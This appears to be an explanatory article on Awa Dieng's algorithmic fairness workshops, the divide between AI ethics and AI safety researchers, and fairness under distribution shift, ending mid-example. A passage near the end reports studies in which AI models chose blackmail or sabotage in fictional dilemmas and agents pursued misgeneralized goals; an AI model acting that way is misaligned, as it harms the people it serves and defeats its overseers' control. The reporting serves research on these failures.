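# Awa Dieng's algorithmic fairness workshops and AI safety

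## Awa Dieng and the fairness workshops, 2020 to 2026

Awa Dieng is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. She founded and still co-organizes a series of workshops on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different people and groups and how to measure and correct unjust differences. The series has run six times since 2020. The early editions mostly covered models that make predictions, such as who will repay a loan. The latest, in April 2026, covered AI agents and the training methods that give AI systems their values. Both are also subjects of AI safety, the research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

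Algorithmic fairness is the most technical part of AI ethics, the research on the moral and social harms of AI, such as discrimination. The term "alignment" is more closely associated with AI safety, where it means making an AI system act on the goals and values that people intend it to have. Fairness researchers now use the word too, sometimes more broadly. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a paper on language models that debate how to allocate hospital resources, defines alignment as steering a model's outputs toward "a specific set of values or normative principles". By that definition, a developer who trains a model to treat old and young patients alike is doing alignment work. The definition leaves out safety researchers' worry that a system may come to pursue goals people did not intend.

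### Dieng's work and public statements

Dieng lists her current interests as fairness, causality, generalization (whether a model or a finding holds beyond the data it came from) and health. Her earlier research was in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations. She worked on estimating the effects of treatments and on whether an estimate from one population applies to another. Her profile on Google's research site still gives her old post as a research associate on the Google Brain team, but by 2024 she was signing the workshop's calls for papers as a member of Google DeepMind.

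Part of her health research examines what fairness should mean outside Western countries. For a study of AI in African health care, she and her colleagues interviewed 50 experts across 17 countries and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. The public was largely positive and trusting, with moderate concern, while the experts focused more on mistrust, ethical problems and systemic barriers. Any fairness study has to choose a sensitive attribute, the trait, such as age, sex or race, by which researchers measure unfair treatment. In a companion study, participants identified colonial history, country of origin and national income as traits that could lead an AI system to be biased, though none of these would be an obvious choice in an audit of an American bank.

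Dieng describes the overarching goal of her work as building trustworthy AI systems that can be "deployed safely", but she does not spell out what "safely" covers. A 2022 paper that she co-wrote uses a similar phrase about medical models whose fairness changes when the data change, a narrower matter than AI safety. She has given invited talks, including one in 2024 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting, but there is no known talk, interview or post in which she discusses AI safety as a field. The workshops' abstracts and calls for papers do not establish her individual views either, because teams of four to eight organizers wrote them jointly, and the ones that Dieng posted went out in the team's name.

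### Two measures of fairness

Early research on algorithmic fairness defined fairness as testable conditions on a model's predictions. Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. Equalized odds requires those rates to be equal among people with the same true outcome.

Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay. It has 100 younger applicants, of whom 30 would repay, and 100 older ones, of whom 60 would. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 30 younger and 60 older applicants. These approvals satisfy equalized odds, because in both groups everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. They violate demographic parity, because the approval rate is 30% for younger applicants and 60% for older ones.

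If the bank now approves 45 people in each group, starting with those who would repay, demographic parity holds, but 15 older applicants who would have repaid are denied loans, and 15 younger applicants get loans they will not repay. Equalized odds fails because younger applicants have a higher approval rate both among people who would repay (100% versus 75%) and among those who would not (about 21% versus zero).

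The clash does not depend on these numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of repayers whom the model approves, and *f* the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The group's overall approval rate is then

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*).

Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the overall rates can match only when *t* = *f*. The model is then no more likely to approve people who would repay than people who would not, which makes it useless to the bank. So whenever the true outcomes differ between groups, any model with predictive value must break at least one of the two conditions.

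Neither formula includes the reason the groups differ. Younger applicants might default more because they have had less time to save or because employers underpay them, or the bank's records might misstate their history. Most people would judge these cases differently, but the approval rates could be the same in all three.

### The six editions

A workshop of this kind is a one-day meeting attached to a large conference, with invited talks, short papers and posters. The first five editions took place at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and the sixth at ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Both are major machine learning conferences. There was no edition in 2025.

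| Date | Conference and place | Theme | Organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NeurIPS, online | Causality and interpretability | Dieng, Schrouff, Kusner, Farnadi, Diaz |
| 13 December 2021 | NeurIPS, online | Causality and robustness | Schrouff, Dieng, Farnadi, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Rateike |
| 3 December 2022 | NeurIPS, New Orleans and online | Causality and privacy | Dieng, Rateike, Farnadi, Fioretto, Kusner, Schrouff |
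| 2023 | NeurIPS | Time | Dieng, Rateike, Farnadi, Fioretto, Schrouff |
| 14 December 2024 | NeurIPS, Vancouver | Metrics and evaluation | Dieng, Rateike, Watson-Daniels, Farnadi, Fioretto |
| 26 April 2026 | ICLR, Rio de Janeiro | Alignment procedures and agentic systems | Tang, Ganesh, Dieng, Rateike, Watson-Daniels, Farnadi, Schrouff, Koyejo |

Golnoosh Farnadi, of McGill University and the Montreal research institute Mila, is the only person besides Dieng who has organized all six workshops. Miriam Rateike, a doctoral student at Saarland University for much of the period, and Jessica Schrouff, who was at DeepMind during the 2022 edition, have each organized five. Several newer organizers first took part as authors. Jamelle Watson-Daniels and Zeyu Tang are listed as authors in the 2023 programme, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time*. Prakhar Ganesh has a paper in the 2024 proceedings,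 *Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, which Rateike, Dieng and colleagues edited.

In their abstract for the first edition, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues called purely statistical measures of fairness an important first step that had met "immediate challenges", and proposed two remedies. With causal methods, a researcher models how a person's traits, circumstances and outcomes influence one another, then uses that model to define the fairness question. For the bank, the question might be whether a rejected applicant would have got the loan if she had been older and everything that follows from age had changed too. Interpretability research makes the workings of an algorithm visible to the people who use it. The organizers hoped that this would make it easier for algorithms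 to "align with our societal values on fairness", using "align" in its everyday sense in 2020, without reference to alignment research. One invited speaker, Ricardo Silva, argued that fair predictions were not enough, because decisions change society and what happens to one person can affect another.

In 2021 the organizers moved closer to the technical concerns of AI safety. In *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness*, Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues placed fairness within "trustworthy machine learning", a family of fields that also includes interpretability, privacy and robustness (a model's ability to keep working when its inputs change or someone attacks it). They asked whether fairness guarantees survive distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used on data that differs from its training data. They also asked how attackers might target fairness by manipulating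 a model's inputs (an adversarial attack) or corrupting its training data (a poisoning attack). The programme included a talk by Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert on the impossibility of fairness-aware learning from corrupted data, and a poster by Anshuman Chhabra and colleagues on attacks that degrade the fairness of clustering algorithms, which sort people or items into groups. Another poster covered fairness among cooperating agents, five years before agents became the workshop's theme.

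The organizers also pointed to a mathematical parallel between individual fairness and local robustness. Individual fairness, unlike the two group measures, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Local robustness requires that a small change to an input make little or no difference to the output. Both limit how much a model's output may change when its input changes slightly. But a fairness researcher has to make a moral judgement about which people count as similar for the decision at hand, while a robustness researcher can often measure similarity with a numerical distance.

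AI safety researchers also study distribution shift and attacks, since a system that behaves well only on familiar inputs is hard to trust with anything important. The 2021 organizers' abstract mentions neither AI safety nor alignment, and the harm that concerned them was still discrimination.

The 2022 workshop moved away from safety again, with privacy as its theme. Researchers usually need to know who belongs to a group to check a model for bias against it, but privacy law or ethical considerations may prevent them from getting that information. In their report on the workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy (AFCP) 2022*, Dieng, Rateike and colleagues (2023) asked how to build fair models without direct access to sensitive attributes, or with access only in encrypted form. Protecting privacy can also cause unfairness. Participants discussed how differential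 privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can infer much about any one person, can hurt under-represented subgroups. A small group has fewer records over which the noise can average out. Participants also asked how the causal approach, which reasons from what would happen if someone changed a cause, can apply to race or birthplace, which nobody can change.

According to the 2022 report, the organizers accepted 23 of the 36 papers and 11 of the 15 one-page abstracts they received. Ten of the accepted papers were about fairness and privacy, six about causal methods, and seven about applications, metrics or ways of reducing bias. More than 100 researchers joined the roundtables. The call for papers, which Dieng (2022) posted as *[NeurIPS 2022 Workshop] Call for Papers*, listed 13 topics, from counterfactual fairness to data policy, but none on safety or alignment.

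The 2023 edition focused on fairness over time, a problem close to the one Silva had raised. Long-term fairness takes into account how decisions change the people they are made about. In the bank example, the 15 younger applicants who default may have damaged credit records, so a rule that looked fair on the day of the decision could leave their group worse off a year later. Rateike's group at Saarland University reported that one of the four contributed talks that year was on *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, a paper she co-wrote.

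The organizers then revisited the definitions of fairness because of large language models. Their abstract for the 2024 NeurIPS workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, sorts existing definitions by whether they concern individuals or groups, whether they are statistical or causal, whether they demand equality between groups or set another aim (such as minimizing the worst-served group's error), and whether they take time into account. Researchers had developed most of these definitions for models that classify people, where one can count approvals and refusals. A chatbot's answer to a medical question has no obvious "positive prediction" to count. The organizers added that a language model's bias toward particular tokens, the fragments of text that make up its output, can distort the fairness test.

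Safety and alignment first appeared by name in the series in that year's call for papers. The last of the seven topics in the call, which Dieng (2024) posted as *[NeurIPS 2024 workshop] Call for Papers*, is "Red-teaming, alignment, safety and other topics related to algorithmic (un)fairness". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. The line may not mean much, since it is a catch-all at the end of a list about metrics and regulation, and none of the eight research papers in the proceedings has "red-teaming", "alignment" or "safety" in its title. But the proceedings are an imperfect guide to the workshop, because authors have been free to present there without publishing. In 2022, only four of the 14 papers under consideration for the proceedings were included.

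By 2026 alignment had moved from the last line of the call to the title of the workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). Agentic systems are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps with little supervision. The organizers argued in their abstract that fairness frameworks built for prediction "no longer suffice" for such systems. A bank's loan model, for example, gives one answer per applicant, and an auditor can compare the answers. An agent that handles the whole application may ask one applicant for more documents, suggest a cheaper loan to another and drop a third, and unfair treatment could enter at any of these steps.

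Two of the nine new topics use terms from alignment research. The call that Dieng (2026) posted as *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop* invites work on "fairness-aware value learning and preference modeling", which means training systems to infer what people want from their choices or ratings, and on governance and oversight for agentic systems. Other topics include the normative foundations of alignment and fairness, cultural differences in alignment, and trade-offs between fairness, alignment and performance. The word "safety", which the organizers had used in 2024, does not appear in the 2026 call or abstract, and no topic covers systems that deceive their overseers or escape human control. The organizers treated alignment mainly as a question of whose values a system learns and who is harmed by its decisions.

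ICLR held a separate workshop on safety in Rio de Janeiro on the same day as the fairness workshop and at the same hours, nine to five. *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond*, organized by Dawn Song and colleagues, covered agents that act autonomously and make irreversible decisions. The two workshops had no organizer in common.

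## The divide between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

The two workshops in Rio de Janeiro were typical of a wider separation between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Each group mostly publishes with its own colleagues, and some on each side think the other is working on the wrong problems.

### Present harms and future harms

Ethics researchers usually start from documented harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites face-analysis software whose error rates vary with race and sex, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models with a hidden bias against some dialects. Ethics researchers tend to look for the cause in the institutions that build and use a system as well as in the model. For example, a bank could correct every error in its loan model and still turn away young applicants whose employers had underpaid them.

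Their second complaint is that AI safety work pays too little attention to harms such as racial discrimination. Many AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to adding safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Silva and Oduro observe that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for racial discrimination (NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions). They also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". If only threats to everyone count as catastrophes, no harm to a single group can qualify, however severe it is. Silva and Oduro reject that standard and, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, argue that it equates the well-being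 of a wealthy white elite with that of humanity.

A study of how far safety research neglects race used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly a result of the method. Each paper got a single label based on its title and abstract, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias in an advanced model would normally have been labeled ethics. The definitions do less to explain why 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which measure a model and not the people it affects.

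Safety researchers are more concerned with systems that do not exist yet. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out so well or so catastrophically that alignment research has to come before the technology. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and cause human extinction. Someone who accepts either argument can agree that present harms are real and still rank them lower. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did so in an interview that Silva and Oduro quote, calling the possibility that AI will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

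A formal argument helps explain why safety researchers expect the danger to grow with capability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarize a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a person who cares about several things but gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, if the system keeps optimizing that goal, the person's situation eventually gets worse without limit.

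Suppose two goods *a* and *b* share a fixed budget, so that *a* + *b* = 1, and a person's well-being is log *a* + log *b*. She is best off when the budget is split equally. A system that maximizes only log *a* shifts the budget towards *a*, and as *b* approaches zero, log *b* falls without limit. A weak system might stop at *b* = 0.3, while a stronger one would get much closer to zero, and neither has to be hostile to harm her.

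Hadfield-Menell, of MIT, offered a second interpretation of the result at a November 2023 Stanford workshop that brought safety and ethics researchers together. Suppose that *a* matters to one person and *b* to another. A system trained only on the first person's preferences then makes the second person worse off. An argument for taking AI safety seriously thus also supports ethics researchers' long-standing demand that developers include the people they tend to overlook. Members of the audience objected that the result assumes the goods are independent. If what helps one person usually helps the other too, the conclusion may not follow.

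### The distraction argument

Ethics researchers often argue that work on speculative catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument". According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some safety advocates have had the opposite fear, that taking up everyday concerns such as job loss would push existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) out of legislation.

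*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that differences in the answers would come from the content. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

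The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had inconsistent effects on views of immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them thought AI slightly more capable of immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of such harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

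There is little sign, then, that warnings about extinction make the public care less about bias or job losses. But ethics researchers also worry about research funding, careers and laws, which could shift even if public opinion stays the same. A survey about news headlines would not measure those changes. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones.

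People who want action on extinction risk may gain from talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

### Whose terms define AI safety

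Some researchers on the ethics side would rather widen AI safety than oppose it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote a 2023 article on AI safety in *Science*. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" research, which studies the risks of an AI system together with the social systems around it.

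They reasoned that, without checks, companies and governments use digital technology to gain money and influence even when this damages democracy or people's rights. "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too," they wrote, as quoted in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). A face-recognition system that never makes a mistake might pass a narrow technical test and still help a government persecute its critics. At the Stanford workshop, Lazar added that researchers cannot set a goal like "safety" without understanding incentives and power as well as the technology.

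Yudkowsky objected to the broader usage. He told Albergotti that he wanted "different names for the project of 'having AIs not kill everyone'" and the project of getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because the two problems require different thinking. He also suspected that researchers on bias were broadening the term to end work on preventing extinction. Albergotti argued that no single agency could handle every effect of AI, and that combining bioweapons with disputes about diversity would expose both to political attack.

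Nelson replied that the critics had the history backwards. She said academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly, and the British government narrowed the definition in 2023 when it announced its AI Safety Institute. According to Albergotti, only a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term at all for most of the preceding decade. The two may be describing different communities. Whether the problems need separate treatment is a different question. It depends partly on how much the two fields' work overlaps, which researchers have begun to measure.

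### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 relevant papers, first using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and then a language model. Of the relevant papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out those with only one paper.

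In one study of co-authorship, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, either AI ethics or AI safety. If researchers chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, because the two camps are similar in size. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration across the divide counts against both camps but is counted only once in the total.

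Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that few people connect the camps, with 58.0% of the shortest paths between them running through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so a few prolific authors connect much of this network whichever camp they belong to. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the divide itself is not due to chance, but it does not show whether the divide is wider than the gap between any other two specialities. Co-authorship data do not show whether the two camps read each other's work.

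In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score the 3,536 with full texts on two scales. Engagement measures how far a paper takes up the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it builds the other field's concerns into its own work.

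| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Open hostility is rare in these papers, though ethics researchers' share of the confrontational ones is more than four times that of safety researchers. Most papers never refer to the other field (75% in ethics and 60% in safety). The labels for the rarer categories are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, agreement was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of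 their own judgements.

The two fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, distribution shift and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most striking overlap in methods for learning human values and preferences. These include reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score another model's outputs during training. About 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones dealt with these methods, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging work might use a reward model to study whose values a system should learn, while confrontational work casts doubt on whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

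Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", joint work on specific shared problems that leaves room for disagreement. One reason is that a safeguard from one field can cause the harm that the other field studies. Some methods for reducing toxic speech, for example, have biased language models against marginalized groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that bridging could weaken useful criticism where the two fields' goals conflict.

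Their count probably misses some of the common ground. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attacks, yet the 2021 fairness workshop was partly about how attackers can make a model unfair. A paper on that subject could easily count as disengaged if it never mentions AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labeled "sociotechnical AI safety", which Lazar and Nelson had called for. They did not cover funding or online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the debate among safety researchers takes place.

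### Safety researchers at the fairness workshops

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their data miss important workshop research, so the data could miss contact between the two fields at workshops like Dieng's. Hadfield-Menell and Javier Rando were both authors in the 2023 programme that Dieng and colleagues organized, the same year as Hadfield-Menell's Stanford talk. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda that appeared a few months later, has 38 authors, including Rando and Kasirzadeh.

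*Panel Discussion* (Heidari, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024), held at the 2024 edition, covered how to rethink fairness for large language models. Its five speakers included Lazar, as well as Jessica Schrouff and Sanmi Koyejo, who both organized other editions. In the 2026 programme (Tang and colleagues), two of the 27 groups of authors include people who have published safety research, Arthur Conmy and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. A few names among dozens are weak evidence of a connection between the fields, and the programmes do not give affiliations, but they do show that safety researchers contributed work to the series before alignment became its theme.

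Golnoosh Farnadi, one of the organizers, used to build tools that inferred people's personalities from their social media activity, and grew uneasy when companies wanted to use them for hiring. She told McGill News that she now studies how AI technologies will be used in society and "what the risks could be". Her example is familiar in AI ethics, and she was not discussing AI safety as a field.

Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, works in both fields. In Stanford Engineering's *Sanmi Koyejo*, he says he studies fairness in health care and belongs to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, where he works on robustness and on models' vulnerability to attack. His group's research page, Stanford University's *Research Topics*, lists alignment, fairness, security and privacy under one heading. He also co-founded Virtue AI, a company that sells AI safety and security products. The safety research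 he describes at Stanford is about making models reliable and secure, not about systems that escape human control. When NJIT, his former university, asked whether people should be alarmed by the rise of AI, he said he was trying to make its impact on society "more beneficial than not".

Even Sanmi Koyejo's funding has been described in both fields' terms. In *Sanmi Koyejo*, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences listed him under a programme called "AI Safety Science". It later listed him under "Science of Trustworthy AI", which is close to the term the fairness organizers used for their own family of fields in 2021.

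## Fairness when the data change

The organizers of the 2021 workshop asked whether fairness guarantees still hold under distribution shift. Data can change for reasons unrelated to the system, as when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's patients. A system's own decisions can also change the data, as when being refused a loan makes it harder for someone to qualify later. People from the fairness workshops have worked on both problems, and each has a counterpart in AI safety.

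### Moving a model to a new hospital

Jessica Schrouff, Awa Dieng and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* with 14 others (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022). Fairness transfers if a model that is fair on its training data stays fair on data from elsewhere.

Their method starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The graph contains the patients' sensitive attributes *A* (here age and sex), the outcome *Y* to be predicted, and the model's inputs *X*. The researchers added an environment variable *S*, equal to 0 for the original data and 1 for the new data. An arrow from *S* to *A* means the mix of patients differs between the two settings. An arrow from *S* to *Y* means patients of the same age and sex have different rates of disease in the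 two settings, or doctors label disease differently. An arrow from *S* to *X* means the same disease in the same kind of patient produces different inputs, perhaps because the clinics use different cameras.

To find out which arrows exist, they tested each variable in turn. For a variable *U* with direct causes pa(*U*), the hypothesis to reject is

*P*(*U* | pa(*U*), *S* = 0) = *P*(*U* | pa(*U*), *S* = 1).

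A skin disease might be more common at the new clinic simply because the patients there are older. The test reweights the cases so that both datasets have the same mix of ages and sexes, then compares the average rate of the disease. If the rates still differ, the setting has a direct effect on the disease, and the graph gains an arrow from *S* to *Y*. Images have too many dimensions to compare this way, so the researchers compared the output of a model trained on the original images. When they applied the test to random splits of a single dataset, it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should.

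The completed graph shows which fairness measures will carry over. In the table, *V* stands for the variables the model uses, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Measure | Stays the same if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | *V* ⊥ *S* given *A* | Within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both settings |
| Equalized odds gap | *V* ⊥ *S* given *A* and *Y* | Among people in the same group with the same true outcome, the inputs have the same distribution |
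| Error for given inputs | *Y* ⊥ *S* given *V* | People with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome |

A change in the data can alter one fairness measure and leave another unchanged. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both age groups. A recession then cuts the share of younger applicants who would repay from 30% to 10% and changes nothing else. Equalized odds still holds. But the approval rate for younger applicants falls from 38% to 26%, while the rate for older ones stays at 56%, so the demographic parity gap grows from 18 points to 30. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that when only the outcome rates within groups change, equalized odds is preserved exactly, while some other criteria can change even though the model stays the same.

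Real changes are rarely that simple. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize skin conditions on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05% on American test cases and 12.86% on Colombian ones. The Colombian patients were older, three skin conditions had different rates even after the reweighting, and the images differed. *S* therefore had arrows to *A*, *Y* and *X*, and none of the conditions in the table held.

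A second model used a patient's first day in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. The researchers developed it on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 in cardiac units of the same hospital system. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from 1% in the general units to 2.7% in the cardiac units. The gap between age groups was about 7% in both types of unit, so a hospital that checked only its size would have missed that it had reversed. In the general units, the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others, while in the cardiac units it performed better for them.

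The most obvious remedy was to adjust the intensive-care predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. When the researchers did this, the accuracy gap fell from 7% to 0.8% in the general units but rose to 11.4% in the cardiac units, where the equalized odds gap also rose from 0.05 to 0.16. Such a correction provably carries over only in special cases, mainly when only the mix of patients changes. Another method keeps only the inputs that meet the conditions in the table, but no observed input met them in the intensive-care case. Methods that adapt a model to each site usually need some labelled cases from that site. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommended steps outside the algorithm as well. Developers could collect data early from the places that will use the model, run it at first without acting on its output, and keep checking its fairness after launch.

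Research since 2025 has produced remedies for narrower cases. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) presents a method for keeping a model fair over a range of group proportions, even when the model isn't given anyone's group. Its tests on income and criminal-justice data simulated the change by reweighting existing records, which is much simpler than a move from American to Colombian clinics. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, found that building human insights into medical imaging models consistently narrowed fairness gaps and improved results on unfamiliar data, though relying on those insights too much could hurt performance. They use "alignment" to mean agreement with human insights about the images, a much narrower sense than safety researchers use.

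### Goals that generalize wrongly

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included distribution shift among its safety problems, with the example of a robot that learns to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office. Later researchers described a more dangerous failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

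Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Its training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

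In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that another team had trained alongside a bot that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following the new bot, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

Fairness can fail to transfer for the same reason. Many models can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data, and no one can tell from the training data alone which is right. But the skin model's failure does not fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires a system that can still do what its designers intended but competently does something else. The skin model became less accurate for some ages than for others, with no sign that it was pursuing a different goal. Safety researchers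 separate the two cases because a capable system with the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that makes mistakes.

The remedies have more in common. Standard training maximizes average reward, and failures in rare situations barely lower that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimizes the worst expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. It proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under the standard objective but not under this one. In simple simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. Fairness researchers apply similar reasoning when they minimize error for the worst-served group. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) surveys related methods that minimize error on the worst of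 several possible data distributions, and it counts fairness as an AI safety issue.

Language models provide a close parallel to the failed correction in intensive care. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had found that AI models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test dilemmas from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the examples included ethical reasoning. But training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate measures. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment.

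Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that it helped and that the benefit survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effect of such documents faded as the tests became less similar to the training material. The two teams used different documents and models, and OpenAI left out the usual safety training, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

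Other researchers try to predict how goals will generalize. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model and trained it further on questions with one label. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with that label but fell from 40% to zero on identical questions with another label. They designed the model to fail this way, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

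### Decisions that change the population

Many fairness methods treat the population as fixed. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain how this can backfire. If a city sends more police to one district, officers record more incidents there, and the records then seem to justify sending even more. An ordinary fairness rule does not guarantee fairness over time and may amplify discrimination.

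An invented example shows why equality at the start may not last. Two groups of borrowers both begin with 60% of their members creditworthy. Each year, a member of group A who is not creditworthy becomes so with probability 0.3, and one who is creditworthy stops being so with probability 0.1. In group B both probabilities are 0.1. If *q* is the creditworthy share of a group, *u* the chance of moving up and *d* the chance of moving down, the share a year later is

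*q*′ = *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*u*.

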